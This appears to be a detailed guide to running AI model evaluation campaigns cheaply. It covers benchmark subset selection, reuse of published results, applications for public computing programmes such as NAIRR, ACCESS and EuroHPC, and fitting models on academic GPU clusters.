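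The group first runs five to ten agents on the full benchmark, or closer to fifteen for a stable selection of tasks, and calculates each task's pass rate. It runs later agents only on tasks whose pass rates fall in a middle band. If fewer than 10% of tasks fall in that band, the group widens it to 25–75% and then, if necessary, to 15–85%. The method failed on SciCode, where only four of 65 tasks qualified.

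The early full runs offset much of the saving. If ten of twenty agents run on every task and the other ten run on 40% of the tasks, the overall saving is 30%, half the 60% saved on each shortened run. The method suits a leaderboard that is likely to add many more agents, or a benchmark for which someone else has already published results for each task.

| Method | Models or agents in the test | Reduction | What it preserved |
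|---|---|---|---|
| Flash-HELM | 7 new models, ranked against 37 earlier ones | Often 100-fold, up to 200-fold | Approximate rank |
| Anchor Points | 87 combinations of model and prompt on GLUE, a set of language tasks | To between 1 and 30 examples | Rank |
| tinyBenchmarks | 395 models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam | 140-fold, from 14,000 questions to 100 | Score, within about 2 points on average |
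| Mid-difficulty tasks | 101 agents on TerminalBench and 13 to 38 on each of six HAL benchmarks | 1.8-fold to 3.3-fold | Rank only |

Hugging Face rounds the reduction for agents to between 2-fold and 3.5-fold. Ndzomga used a rank correlation to measure how closely rankings agreed. It is 1 when two orderings match exactly and about 0 when they are unrelated. Excluding SciCode, the mid-difficulty subsets averaged 0.94 and never fell below 0.87, while a random sample of the same size could fall to 0.54. Predicted scores were much less reliable than rankings. With a new scaffold on Online Mind2Web, they could be worse than guessing the average score for every agent.

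The rank correlations are probably somewhat too high. Ndzomga compared each agent's result on the subset with its result on the whole benchmark, which includes the same attempts, so a lucky success raises both. Results from a fresh run on the subset would agree less well with those from the whole benchmark.

### Whether subsets still rank newer models

All the methods that choose particular questions rely on results from older models, while a public campaign is mostly meant to test new ones. Maia Polo and colleagues tested their method on models released in a three-week period around New Year 2024, and their estimates for MMLU were still within 1.9 points on average. Those models were newer, but not necessarily much stronger.

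Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, ran a harsher test on seven benchmarks from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open-weight models. They used 30 models from the weaker half of the leaderboard to build subsets with a tenth of the questions, then tried those subsets on the strongest 30% of models. For comparison, they built other subsets using models from across the whole range.

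| Method | Typical error, similar models | Typical error, stronger models | Pairs in the right order, similar models | Pairs in the right order, stronger models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowyer and colleagues' own method | 1.9 points | 11.4 points | 92% | 76% |
| tinyBenchmarks | 2.4 points | 4.3 points | 90% | 87% |
| Anchor Points | 4.9 points | 11.7 points | 87% | 84% |
| Plain random sample | 3.5 points | 3.8 points | 88% | 88% |
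| Random sample with correction | 3.0 points | 3.6 points | 88% | 88% |

Bowyer and colleagues' method picks questions that best predict the overall score while overlapping little with each other. It was the most accurate method on familiar models but ranked the fewest pairs of stronger models correctly. Random sampling's performance barely changed, because it doesn't depend on how older models performed. The corrected version of random sampling also uses older models' results to predict the new model's answers to the remaining questions, then adjusts for the error in such predictions on the sampled questions.

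A new model family led to much smaller errors than a jump in ability. When Bowyer and colleagues held out a whole family, such as Qwen or Llama, and tested on it, their method's error stayed at about 1.9 points. A carefully chosen subset is therefore reasonable for another mid-sized open-weight model, but a random sample, preferably with the correction, is safer for a new frontier model.

Two other studies are consistent with these findings. *Random Is Almost Enough?* (2026) tests BestRand, which chooses among random subsets of questions by how well they match the results of models already run on the full benchmark. BestRand had its largest advantage when only a few models had complete results, as is usual for a new benchmark, and it remained competitive when hundreds or thousands did. It performed worse when subsets were matched only to the results of low-scoring models. *Submodular Benchmark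 Selection* (2026) examines choosing whole benchmarks instead of questions. On HELM Lite, a smaller version of HELM, every method it tested predicted results for new models less accurately than results for randomly chosen models.

The evidence for agents is more encouraging but covers a short period. TerminalBench grew from 50 to 101 agents in the three and a half months after October 2025, with seventeen new types of scaffold. Ndzomga reselected the mid-difficulty tasks as each agent arrived, and the rank correlation averaged 0.975. The agents improved gradually over those months, but a sudden leap could make previously impossible tasks solvable, and the filter removes those tasks.

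### Why training-based benchmarks resist

None of this helps much when the benchmark requires training a model. Evaluating one design on The Well, the physics collection described earlier, takes 80 separate training runs. Scoring the trained models on a tenth of the test examples would save almost no computing time, because training uses nearly all of it.

The group could drop some of the sixteen datasets, but each covers different physics, and Perlitz and colleagues' results suggest that cutting datasets is the riskiest way to save compute. Trying one learning rate instead of five would reduce the compute needed from 960 H100-hours to 192, but it would put any design that needs a different rate at a disadvantage.

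Precomputing the results works for some narrow questions. NAS-Bench-101, a benchmark for methods that search for good neural network designs, used over 100 years of processor time on Google's TPU chips to train the candidate designs in advance. Researchers can now look up results for those designs instead of doing runs that take between one and more than 100 GPU-hours each. Hugging Face found no general way to compress these benchmarks.

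### Reusing published results

Reusing a result that someone else has shared avoids paying for a new run. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) describes a shared format and public database of the same name for evaluation results, and reports that it covers 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks. Each record describes one evaluation run of one model. Converters turn logs from three common evaluation programs, HELM, Inspect AI and lm-eval-harness, into the format.

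| Part of the record | Required? | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | Yes | Format version, a unique run label and the date of the record |
| Source | Yes | Who supplied the result, whether it came from a run or a publication, and any tie to the model's developer |
| Software | Yes | The evaluation program and its version |
| Model | Yes, but the platform that ran it is optional | The model's name, its developer and how the evaluator reached it |
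| Results | Yes | The benchmark, the source of its data, the score and how to read the metric |
| Generation settings | No | Temperature (how random the model's choice of words is), maximum length and, for agents, tools and limits |
| Individual answers | No | Prompts, outputs and scores for each question, in a linked file |

A valid record can still contain too little information to replace a run. Batzner and colleagues required few fields so that the database could accept old results, most of which lack important details. Over 98% of results do not identify the platform that ran the model. Averaged across the 31 source formats, only 23% of records include the temperature.

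The same model can get very different scores on what looks like the same benchmark. Published MMLU scores for Meta's LLaMA 65B include both 63.7 and 48.8, and the difference came from the evaluation software. Batzner and colleagues reran three models on fourteen HELM benchmarks and compared the individual answers with the official records. On one benchmark, the same recipe had selected different examples because the data-processing software had changed the order of the rows. On another, the official record contained empty answers from the Pythia model, which scored zero, while the rerun produced real answers.

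An old result can replace a new run if both use the same model version, questions, prompt or scaffold, settings, token budget and scoring method, including any judge model. The serving platform should match too, unless the group has checked that it makes no difference. If individual answers are available, the group can rerun perhaps 50 questions and compare the answers one by one. Some disagreement is normal when a model's output is partly random. On WikiFact, a test of factual recall, about 92% of the scores matched. If any of these setup details is missing, the old score can still help the group decide which models to run, but it shouldn't be presented as comparable to new scores.

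Batzner and colleagues estimate that reproducing the whole database would cost $221,000 with a mid-priced model and $368,000 with an expensive one, including judging. The estimate assumes short answers of about 20 tokens, so long reasoning or agent runs would raise it a lot. It also covers the whole database, while a given campaign would save only the cost of the runs it would otherwise have done. Hugging Face argues that using each expensive result twice would save more than all the compression methods together. Three of the Hugging Face article's four authors also worked on Every Eval Ever. The claim is plausible for training-based benchmarks, where compression barely works. For agents, halving the number of runs would save about as much as the mid-difficulty filter.

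*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) describes BenchPress, a method that estimates a model's missing benchmark scores from its published ones. It used a table with 76.7% of its entries missing, where some benchmarks had results for only two models. A group could use such estimates to decide which real runs would be most informative. A predicted score does not count towards coverage and should be clearly labelled if it appears in a results table at all.

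### Signs that a subset has stopped working

The clearest sign that a subset has become too easy is that a new model gets nearly everything in it right. The score then has little room to rise, so it may not show that the next model is better. For a mid-difficulty subset, the warning comes earlier, when recent agents' pass rates rise above 70% on many of the tasks.

Maia Polo and colleagues expect the subset's predictions to have larger errors for models that fail simple questions but solve complicated ones, and they recommend updating the anchors regularly with results from newer models. A group can check for such errors by giving each new model a small random sample of the questions left out of the subset. With 50 such questions, the standard error is about 7 points, so a result more than 14 points from the prediction suggests that the subset no longer represents the benchmark.

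Occasional full runs provide a stronger check. Ndzomga recommends choosing new tasks if the rank correlation between the subset and the full benchmark falls below 0.75. That threshold is lenient for subsets that averaged 0.94, and the correlation means little with only a few models. With five models, it is still 0.8 after two separate pairs of neighbours swap places. If a group can do only a few full runs, the newest and strongest models are the best choice, because the subset is most likely to fail on them.

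## Applying for public computing time

A group that has cut its evaluation campaign to the runs it needs still has to find GPUs. Public programmes in the United States, Europe and the United Kingdom give researchers time on national supercomputers, often far more than an evaluation campaign would use. Timing is a harder problem than quantity because most programmes grant a lot of computing once, for a year or less, while a public leaderboard needs small amounts at short notice for as long as companies keep releasing models.

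### The US National AI Research Resource

The National Science Foundation (NSF), a US government research funder, launched the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) as a pilot in January 2024. It gives US researchers access to government-funded supercomputers and to services that companies contribute. Michael, Middelkoop and Hart (2026), in *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources*, list benchmarking existing models as one of its example uses. Their January 2026 catalogue also includes Anthropic and OpenAI, so a group can apply to one programme for both GPU time to run open-weight models and API credits to run closed ones.

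Universities, non-profits, government agencies and small companies with federal grants can apply. Everyone on the project has to work through an eligible organisation physically based in the US, but only a few of the machines are restricted to US citizens. The project must involve AI, and the group must make its results openly available, which a public campaign does anyway. NAIRR provides no money for the research itself, so salaries have to come from other funding, which NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions* tells applicants to have in place.

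The request is at most three pages, plus CVs and references. About one page covers the scientific goal, another covers the computing and storage, and the rest describes the team and any technical help it needs. At least two reviewers read each request, in rounds held roughly monthly with a soft deadline on the 15th. A committee that includes the resource providers then matches successful projects to machines or services.

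Successful applicants hear within three months, and many probably hear sooner. *NAIRR Program*, from Argonne's computing centre (ALCF), gives the end of the month as the decision date for requests that arrive by the 15th, while NAIRR's own FAQ gives the end of the following month. Setting up accounts takes another one to three weeks, and the group has 12 months to use the award.

NAIRR also offers a start-up award of up to three months on a single resource. Applicants fill in an online form, with an optional one-page document, and get an answer within two weeks. The amount is capped, but a pilot needs little computing and provides the measurements for a full request. The whole process takes about five months: two weeks of waiting for the start-up award, a month of testing, three months for the full decision and three weeks of setup.

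In September 2026, NSF announced an operations centre to turn the pilot into a permanent programme. The pilot had been due to expire in January 2026, according to Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government's AI research infrastructure* (2026). Bruch's *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (2026) reports that the San Diego Supercomputer Center will lead the centre with a $35 million award over five years. The award pays for coordination, user support and a single national portal.

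Neither Bruch's article nor NSF's announcement announces a change to who can apply, how much they can request or how long decisions take. A group should still plan around the January rules, though the application website will probably change when the portal opens. NAIRR will also gain some capacity from Nexus, a supercomputer that Georgia Tech built with $20 million from NSF and opened in October (Georgia Tech, 2026). At least 90% of Nexus's capacity, however, goes to researchers through ACCESS, another NSF programme.

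### What ACCESS credits buy

ACCESS allocates time on NSF-funded machines to researchers in all the sciences. Applicants do not need an existing grant, but since September 2025 they have needed an affiliation with a US institution and a matching email address, according to ACCESS's *Important update* (2025). Successful applicants receive credits, which they exchange for time on a particular machine. ACCESS's *Project Types* lists four sizes of award.

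| Award | Credits | Application | H100-hours on DeltaAI | Runs from the first half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explore | 400,000 | Short overview | 3,000 | 38 |
| Discover | 1.5 million | One page | 11,250 | 145 |
| Accelerate | 3 million | Up to three pages, with panel review | 22,500 | 290 |
| Maximize | None; awarded directly in machine time | Up to ten pages, with panel review every six months | Depends on the request | Depends on the request |

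The last two columns are estimates for DeltaAI, a machine with 456 H100s at the University of Illinois. According to Illinois Computes' *DeltaAI*, requests for less than 11,250 H100-hours should go through the Explore and Discover awards. The limit for Discover is 1.5 million credits, so an H100-hour must equal about 133 credits. A run here means 1,000 questions with long reasoning and takes 39 GPU-hours, the average from *Don't Pass@k*.

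ACCESS releases half the credits at the start and half after a progress report. The first half of an Explore award is about 1,500 H100-hours, enough to run the twelve open-weight models from the earlier example on three benchmarks. Renting the same hours as the whole award would cost $11,550 at the $3.85 hourly rate used earlier. ACCESS asks applicants for a short overview and checks only that they are eligible and the machine is suitable.

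The number of runs is much less certain than the number of hours. Judging by the slowest and fastest configurations in *Don't Pass@k*, 1,500 hours could cover from 16 to 300 runs. Careless scheduling can reduce that number because NCSA, which operates DeltaAI, counts each hour on a reserved whole node (one computer in the cluster, with four GPUs) as four GPU-hours, according to its *Job Accounting*. A group that reserves whole nodes but uses only one GPU in each would get nine average runs instead of 38.

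A credit provides a similar amount of computing on at least one other machine. Jetstream2, a cloud system for researchers, gives one unit of computing per credit. *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* (Michael and Middelkoop, 2025) includes an example in which a virtual machine with half an A100, an older Nvidia data-centre GPU, uses 32 units an hour. At that rate, an Explore award would provide the equivalent of 6,250 full A100-hours. Illinois Computes treats one H100-hour as roughly two A100-hours, which would make DeltaAI's 3,000 hours equivalent to about 6,000 A100-hours.

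Jetstream2 charges for a virtual machine even when nobody is using it. Leaving the half-A100 machine on all year would use about 280,000 credits, or 70% of an Explore award. People who run a leaderboard only occasionally can stop the charge by "shelving" the machine between runs.

Each machine's operator sets its exchange rate. Since March 2025, operators have been able to change these rates easily in response to demand, according to ACCESS's *Announcements*. If DeltaAI raised its rate from 133 to 200 credits per hour before the group received the second half of its credits, that half would provide 1,000 hours instead of 1,500. Exchanging credits early presumably avoids this, but it commits the group to one machine. According to ACCESS's *Credit Exchange and Calculator*, an operator may also reduce or decline an exchange because the machine is unsuitable for the work or too busy.

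### EuroHPC's science and industry tracks

EuroHPC is an EU body that buys supercomputers and gives out free time on them. Its AI awards have one track for science and three for industry. Only companies may use the industrial tracks, but the science track is also open to universities, research institutes and public authorities, according to EuroHPC JU's *FAQs*. The sizes below come from *Access to the EuroHPC JU Supercomputers*, a set of Czech slides from 2025 by the National Competence Centre in HPC.

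| Track | Open to universities? | Size | Decision time | Period of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI for Science and Collaborative EU Projects | Yes | 20,000 to 90,000 node-hours | 1 month after a cut-off date | 12 months |
| Playground | No | 5,000 GPU-hours | 2 working days | Up to 3 months |
| Fast Lane | No | 10,000 to 50,000 GPU-hours | 4 working days | Up to 3 months |
| Large Scale | No | 50,000 to 2.4 million GPU-hours | 2 weeks after a cut-off date | Up to 12 months |

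The science track lasted six months in 2025, but EUSPA's *High-Performance Computing* (2026) lists it as 12 months. It describes awards as first-come, first-served, with bimonthly cut-off dates. If "bimonthly" means every two months, a group that just misses a cut-off will wait about three months for a decision. The slides also describe the track as supporting work within EU-funded programmes, so a group without EU funding should check that it qualifies before writing a proposal.

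Playground would suit a leaderboard best because its awards are modest and decisions come within two days, but universities cannot use it. The science track's minimum of 20,000 node-hours is awkwardly large. If each node has four GPUs, as DeltaAI's nodes do, that is 80,000 GPU-hours, over 100 times what the twenty-model campaign would need. Even evaluating HELM's open models took only about a quarter of that minimum. The track better suits training-based benchmarks like The Well, where 80,000 H100-hours would cover 83 model designs.

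EuroHPC also has a "Benchmark Access" award of 200 to 2,500 node-hours, with decisions two weeks after a monthly cut-off. The award is for measuring how well a program runs on larger numbers of processors, although its size and speed would suit an evaluation campaign. ACCESS also lists benchmarking, alongside testing code, among the uses for Explore and Discover, and may mean the same thing by it. An applicant to either programme should write "evaluating AI models" rather than "benchmarking" and explain what the runs will measure.

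### The UK AI Research Resource

The UK's AI Research Resource began with two supercomputers, Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol and Dawn at the University of Cambridge. It serves universities, companies and the public sector. Startups can also get time through Sovereign AI, a government-backed venture fund. UK universities can also apply to EuroHPC, which lists the UK among the countries eligible for the EU's share of time on machines acquired before 2020.

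In November 2026, the government published an evaluation of the resource by the consultancy London Economics. *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) reports that 43 universities ran 414 projects and that capacity met demand during the period studied. The vast majority of users surveyed thought the benefits outweighed the effort of getting access. But London Economics found early signs that capacity was limiting use, particularly as Sovereign AI allocates more time. University groups will probably face more competition than the early users did.

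In a separate government-commissioned report, Technopolis forecasts that demand for AI computing will grow about thirtyfold by 2031, from 33–40 billion H100-hours a year to 1.1 trillion. The government plans to expand the AI Research Resource twentyfold by 2030. The forecast totals are hard to believe. Even 33 billion hours would keep about 3.8 million H100s running all year, and Technopolis estimates that national programmes meet about 15% of current demand, which alone would take more than 560,000 H100s. Growing demand is plausible, but the exact figures are too doubtful for a group to plan around.

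The US faces similar pressure. The National Academies' *NSF Cyberinfrastructure in an Age of Change and Challenge* (2026) finds that the number of researchers who rely on shared computing and the cost of the hardware are both rising faster than public investment.

### Grant cycles and model releases

A leaderboard that tests one new open-weight model a week on a single 1,000-question benchmark needs about 39 GPU-hours a week, or 2,000 a year. An Explore award on DeltaAI would cover a year of this testing with about a third left over. EuroHPC's smallest science award would cover forty years, but the group running the leaderboard would have to use the time within 12 months.

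New models and agents come out faster than groups can get computing awards. The number of agents on TerminalBench doubled in slightly less time than the longest wait for a full NAIRR award and account setup. A group that applies only after seeing an interesting model will often publish its results after newer models have replaced that model.

A group can avoid most of this delay by applying before it knows which models it will test. One 12-month award can then cover every open-weight model released that year, as long as the request includes time for them. Time for unreleased models is harder to justify than time for a fixed list, because NAIRR wants applicants to be ready to use their awarded resources immediately. A strong request would probably start with a large batch of existing models and add a smaller reserve of time for new ones, based on how many the group added the year before.

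Renewals can still leave a gap. NAIRR lets a group have several projects at once, so the group can apply for its next award about four months before the current one ends. ACCESS suits long-running work better because its three smaller awards can last as long as the research grant that supports them, but the group can receive at most 3 million credits in total over a three-year grant. On DeltaAI, that is 7,500 H100-hours a year, enough for weekly additions to three benchmarks.

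A small cash reserve may cover urgent runs more cheaply than a better application would. At $3.85 per GPU-hour, an average run costs about $150 on rented GPUs. A group could rent GPUs for the few models that attract immediate attention and use its allocation for the rest. Renting for all 52 weekly runs would cost less than $8,000, though models that need many GPUs to fit in memory could cost a lot more.

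### What a good resource justification contains

Reviewers want to see how an applicant calculated the requested hours from the planned experiments. Michael and Middelkoop give an example of a weak application for 18,000 node-hours (72,000 GPU-hours) on a Texas machine with four A100s per node. The applicants cite four kinds of earlier experiment in support, which together used at most 5,600 GPU-hours. They never say how many experiments they plan to run, so a reviewer can't tell why they need thirteen times as much.

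One of the examples that Michael and Middelkoop rate as excellent starts from a single measurement, the roughly 500 A100-hours the team had already used to train its model on the same dataset. The example then lists the number of training runs for each of four tasks, 200 in total, and divides the work between two machines.

An evaluation request can use the same method, with the time per answer measured in a pilot. Suppose a group wants to test twelve open-weight models on four benchmarks of 1,000 questions each, and expects to add eight new models during the year. With invented but realistic times, its estimate might look like this:

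| Work | Answers | GPU time per answer | H100-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 small models | 20,000 | 30 seconds | 167 |
| 4 medium models | 16,000 | 120 seconds | 533 |
| 3 large models | 12,000 | 330 seconds | 1,100 |
| 8 future models, at the average of the twelve above | 32,000 | 135 seconds | 1,200 |
| 15% for failed runs | | | 450 |
| **Total** | **80,000** | | **3,450** |

For a model that uses four GPUs at once, the time per answer has to include the time on all four. At 133 credits per hour, the total is about 460,000 credits, which is slightly too much for an Explore award. The first half of a Discover award would be enough.

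The text around the table should explain the choices a reviewer might question. The group can justify using 1,000 questions per benchmark by giving the expected standard error, and planning for eight future models by citing its record from the previous year. It should also say which GPUs it used in the pilot, because a time measured on an A100 does not apply directly to an H100.

Applicants also need to calculate storage. The text of 80,000 answers, at about 15,000 tokens each, takes up roughly 5 GB. The models take up far more space. One with 100 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, needs 200 GB, so ten of that size need 2 TB.

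### Why programmes cut or refuse requests

Michael and colleagues list the common mistakes in NAIRR requests. Applicants ignore the required outline, fail to show that the method has scientific merit, or ask for far more computing than they have ever managed. Some write the request like a research grant proposal, when reviewers mainly need to know what the group will run and why it needs that much time. A start-up award is a good way for an evaluation group to address doubts about its readiness, because the group can then report completed runs on the machine it is requesting.

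Some refusals are purely administrative. ACCESS denies new requests, including extensions, if the lead researcher or any user does not meet the affiliation and email rules. An international collaboration may therefore have to leave its overseas members off the account list and have its US members run the jobs.

A sound request can still be reduced because a machine is full. NAIRR's matching committee may change the amount or move the project to a different resource. A move could delay an evaluation group by weeks if its software works only on Nvidia GPUs, so the request should name the types of GPU on which the group has tested its software.

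The evidence on how often cuts happen is limited and rather old. In the Maximize round that closed in September 2024, ACCESS awarded 90 projects an average of 90% of what they had requested. It received 91 proposals in what appears to be the same round, and said at the time that it had room to award more. Those were large requests from experienced users, and demand has probably grown since.

### Which awards can pay for closed models

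Of these four programmes, only NAIRR clearly offers a way to pay for closed models. In another example that Michael and Middelkoop rate as excellent, the applicants requested $16,000 in OpenAI credits to run a public data service for a year. They estimated their monthly input and output tokens from a test and multiplied them by the prices of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. Their monthly total of $1,335 should have been $1,375. At GPT-6 Sol's prices, $16,000 would pay for about 100 runs of 1,000 questions with long reasoning.

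A particular company's resources may no longer be available when a group applies. UCR Research Computing's *KB008* (2026), a University of California guide, also lists credits for OpenAI and Anthropic, but Amazon, Google Cloud and Nvidia's cloud service had paused their contributions by January 2026. NAIRR's website has the current catalogue.

Researchers can exchange ACCESS credits for computing time and storage on particular machines, and EuroHPC and the UK resource provide time on supercomputers. Researchers can't use any of these to pay a company for tokens, but they can use them for other work, such as running sandboxes or an open-weight judge model.

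Suppose the group also runs the eight closed models from the earlier example on the same four benchmarks, and two of the four companies are Anthropic and OpenAI. If each model costs as much to run as GPT-6 Sol, running the four Anthropic and OpenAI models would take about $2,800 in credits, including 15% for failed runs, which NAIRR could cover. The group would need another $2,800, in cash or other credits, for the remaining four.

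## Running models on university and national GPUs

Once it has an allocation, the group must check whether each open-weight model fits on the available GPUs. A model that needs many GPUs at once usually waits longer in the queue, and it uses more of the allocation per hour.

### Whether a model fits

A GPU works quickly only on data in its own memory, so the whole model has to fit there. The parameters take up:

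memory = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

Many models store each parameter in two bytes (16 bits). At that size, a model with 8 billion parameters needs about 16 GB of memory and fits easily on one 80 GB GPU. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, with 405 billion parameters, needs about 810 GB. A common type of node has eight 80 GB GPUs, or 640 GB, so this model has to run across two nodes. On Sophia, the Argonne cluster described in *FIRST*, it would usually need three, because most of Sophia's GPUs have only 40 GB.

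The model also needs memory for the text it is working on. For every token of the prompt and answer, it stores numbers called keys and values in each layer and uses them to write the next token. The size of this "KV cache" is:

tokens × 2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number

Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, eight key-value heads and 128 numbers per head. At 16 bits, its key-value cache takes about 131 KB per token, or about 2 GB for an answer of 15,000 tokens. An 80 GB GPU has 64 GB left after loading the parameters, enough for roughly 30 such answers at once. The 405B model has 126 layers, so the same answer takes 7.7 GB. Two nodes have 470 GB left after loading its parameters, enough for about 60 answers. Some newer models compress the cache, so this calculation overestimates the memory they need.

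Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has about a trillion parameters. At 16 bits it would need 2,000 GB, or four nodes. Moonshot released it with 4-bit parameters, which take half a byte each, so the formula gives 500 GB and the model should fit on one node. NHR@FAU (2026), a national computing centre at the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg in Germany, ran it on eight cards with 96 GB each. That should have left 268 GB for the cache, but the centre reports that the parameters barely fitted and left little room. One likely reason is that 4-bit models usually keep some parameters at higher precision. The total size of a model's files is therefore a safer guide to the memory it needs than its parameter count.

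Kimi K2.6 is a mixture-of-experts model, like most of the largest open-weight models now. Each layer contains many small networks called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. In Moonshot's later Kimi K3, the router picks 16 of 896 experts, according to SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model*. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* reports that the model has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 104 billion of them for each token.

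The group still has to load all 2.8 trillion parameters, because the router chooses experts again for every token. If the router spread its choices evenly, a batch of 256 tokens would use about 99% of the experts in a layer. A mixture-of-experts model therefore saves computing but not memory. For example, Qwen3.5-397B uses 17 billion parameters per token, while the smaller Qwen3.6-27B uses all 27 billion. The larger model does less arithmetic per token but needs 397 GB of memory at 8 bits per parameter, compared with 54 GB for the smaller one at 16 bits.

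Even at 4 bits per parameter, Kimi K3 needs about 1,400 GB of memory, which takes three 640 GB nodes. In November 2026, Moonshot released the parameters of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the largest open-weight model so far, according to People's Daily Online's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026).

Universities may find it increasingly hard to keep up with the size of models. Kimi K3 (2026) has seven times as many parameters as Llama 3.1 405B (2024), though 4-bit storage limits the increase in memory to about 70%. *Survey of HPC in US Research Institutions* (Shu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) estimates that US university clusters grow by about 18% a year, or 39% over two years, compared with 43% a year for national laboratories and 78% for industry.

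### What lower precision changes

Storing parameters in fewer bits means rounding them. At 8 bits, Llama 3.1 405B takes 405 GB and fits on one node, leaving memory for about 30 answers of 15,000 tokens at once. The group then needs half as many GPUs, and its jobs will probably start sooner.

Rounding also changes the model slightly. When two possible next tokens are almost equally likely, rounding can change which one the model picks, and in long reasoning one different token can lead to a different final answer. A campaign that runs a rounded copy therefore measures that copy's score, which might differ from the original's.

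How much this matters depends partly on who did the rounding. The National Research Platform's *Available Models* lists the precision of each model hosted on the platform, a GPU cluster spread across many US sites. In the table, "native" means the developer released the model at that precision, "official" means the developer also made a rounded copy, and "community" means someone else made the rounded copy. The last column shows the result of the formula above.

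| Model | Parameters | Precision | Version | Memory for parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 27 billion | 16-bit | Native | 54 GB |
| gpt-oss-120b | 120 billion | 4-bit | Native | 60 GB |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 230 billion | 8-bit | Native | 230 GB |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 397 billion | 8-bit | Official | 397 GB |
| GLM-5.1 | 744 billion | 4-bit | Community | 372 GB |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 trillion | 4-bit | Native | 500 GB |

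Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 as a 4-bit model, so running it at 4 bits loses nothing. A loss of quality is harder to rule out for GLM-5.1, from the Chinese company Zhipu. At 8 bits it would take 744 GB, too much for a 640 GB node, but a community version is half that size. The catalogue states that this version preserves quality but gives no benchmark scores.

A group can check whether a rounded copy of a model scores lower than the original by running the same questions on both. Suppose only the original is right on 4% of 1,000 questions and only the rounded copy is right on 3%. The standard error of the paired difference is 0.84 points, so a real loss of 1 point would be hard to tell from chance. Reducing the standard error to 0.5 points would take about 2,800 questions. The check also requires enough GPUs to run the original, and a group that has them might as well use the original throughout.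 A group that can only run a rounded copy should report the precision alongside the score.

### From throughput to GPU-hours

Once a model fits, the group can work out how much of its allocation a run will use:

GPU-hours = answers × tokens per answer × number of GPUs ÷ (tokens per second × 3,600)

"Tokens per second" is the combined rate for all the answers being generated at once. In *FIRST*'s batch test, Llama 3.3 70B produced 2,117 tokens per second on eight A100s. At that speed, 1,000 answers of 15,000 tokens would take just under two hours, or 15.7 GPU-hours.

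That is well below the average of 39 GPU-hours from the mathematics experiment in *Don't Pass@k*. Answers in the Argonne test averaged about 870 tokens, which may explain part of the gap. Long answers fill the cache, so the GPUs can work on fewer of them at once. The group should measure throughput in a pilot with its own questions and answer lengths, because a published speed could easily be too high by a factor of two or more.

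The number of answers being generated at once can affect speed as much as the hardware does. GPUs have to read the model's parameters from memory to generate each token, but they can use the same read for many answers. In one-minute tests through Argonne's web interface, Llama 3.3 70B produced 217 tokens per second with 50 sessions and 2,134 with 700. At the lower speed, the run above would use 153 GPU-hours instead of about 16. In two-minute tests, the speeds were 472 and 1,372 tokens per second, a smaller but still nearly threefold difference.

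Using more nodes finishes the run sooner but may use more GPU-hours. When Argonne ran four copies of the model on four nodes, they produced 2.88 times as many tokens per second as one copy. At that rate, a run would finish in about a third of the time but use 39% more GPU-hours. *FIRST* attributes the lost efficiency to the software that sends requests to the different copies. A group running its own jobs can avoid most of this loss by giving each copy a fixed quarter of the questions.

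### Queues, time limits and idle GPUs

Most academic clusters use a scheduler, a program such as Slurm or PBS that holds each job until enough GPUs are free. Each research group states in advance how many GPUs its job needs and for how long. This system works well for simulations that run unattended for hours, but evaluation runs often run into the same few problems.

| Problem | Sign | What usually helps |
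|---|---|---|
| Long queue | The job stays "pending" or "queued" and writes no log | Ask for fewer GPUs or a shorter time |
| Time limit | The log stops partway and the scheduler records a timeout | Save each answer as it arrives, then resume with the missing ones |
| Slow loading | GPU memory fills up while utilisation stays near zero | Run all the benchmarks for one model in the same job |
| Idle GPUs | Memory is full but utilisation is low or keeps dropping | Send more questions at once |
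| Too little memory | An "out of memory" error, either at the start or once answers get long | Use more GPUs, or work on fewer answers at once |

Many clusters stop every job after a day or two. At the rate of the slowest configuration in *Don't Pass@k*, 1,000 questions take 93 GPU-hours, which is nearly four days on one GPU or about a day on four. A group can split the questions across several jobs, but each job has to load the model again.

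Loading a large model uses many GPU-hours because all the reserved GPUs sit idle until it finishes. On Sophia, a model that is not already running may take 10 to 15 minutes to load, according to ALCF's guide to its inference service. Fifteen minutes on eight GPUs uses 2 GPU-hours. Splitting the 70B run into ten jobs would add nine more loads, or 18 GPU-hours, which is more than the 15.7 needed to generate the answers.

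GPUs can also sit idle at the end of a run. If the last answer has 60,000 tokens left to write at 30 tokens per second, it will occupy the node for another 33 minutes and use 4.4 GPU-hours. Putting the next benchmark's questions in the same job keeps the GPUs busy during that time. Agent benchmarks leave gaps throughout the run because the model waits for each tool to finish, and the group can fill those gaps by running many rollouts at once.

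### Argonne's inference service

Without a shared service, each group has to work out how much memory a model needs, install the software and load the model on its own. Argonne's service does this once for everyone, using FIRST, the system described in the paper of the same name.

A researcher logs in with an account from their institution and sends a request to the gateway, a web server outside the cluster. The gateway checks who the user is, limits the rate of requests and records them. It then passes each request to software on the cluster through Globus Compute, a service for running functions on remote machines. If the model is already running, it answers straight away. If not, the software submits a job to the cluster's scheduler, waits for GPUs and loads the model. vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running language models, then produces the answer.

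The service calls a loaded model "hot" and a request for an unloaded one a "cold start". Argonne reserves ten of Sophia's 24 nodes for inference, according to ALCF's guide. Five keep popular models hot, and the other five rotate through models that users request. A rotating model stays loaded for up to 24 hours, but the service removes it after two hours without requests. An evaluation group should therefore have its questions ready before its first request, because it may face another cold start if it pauses for an afternoon to fix its grading software.

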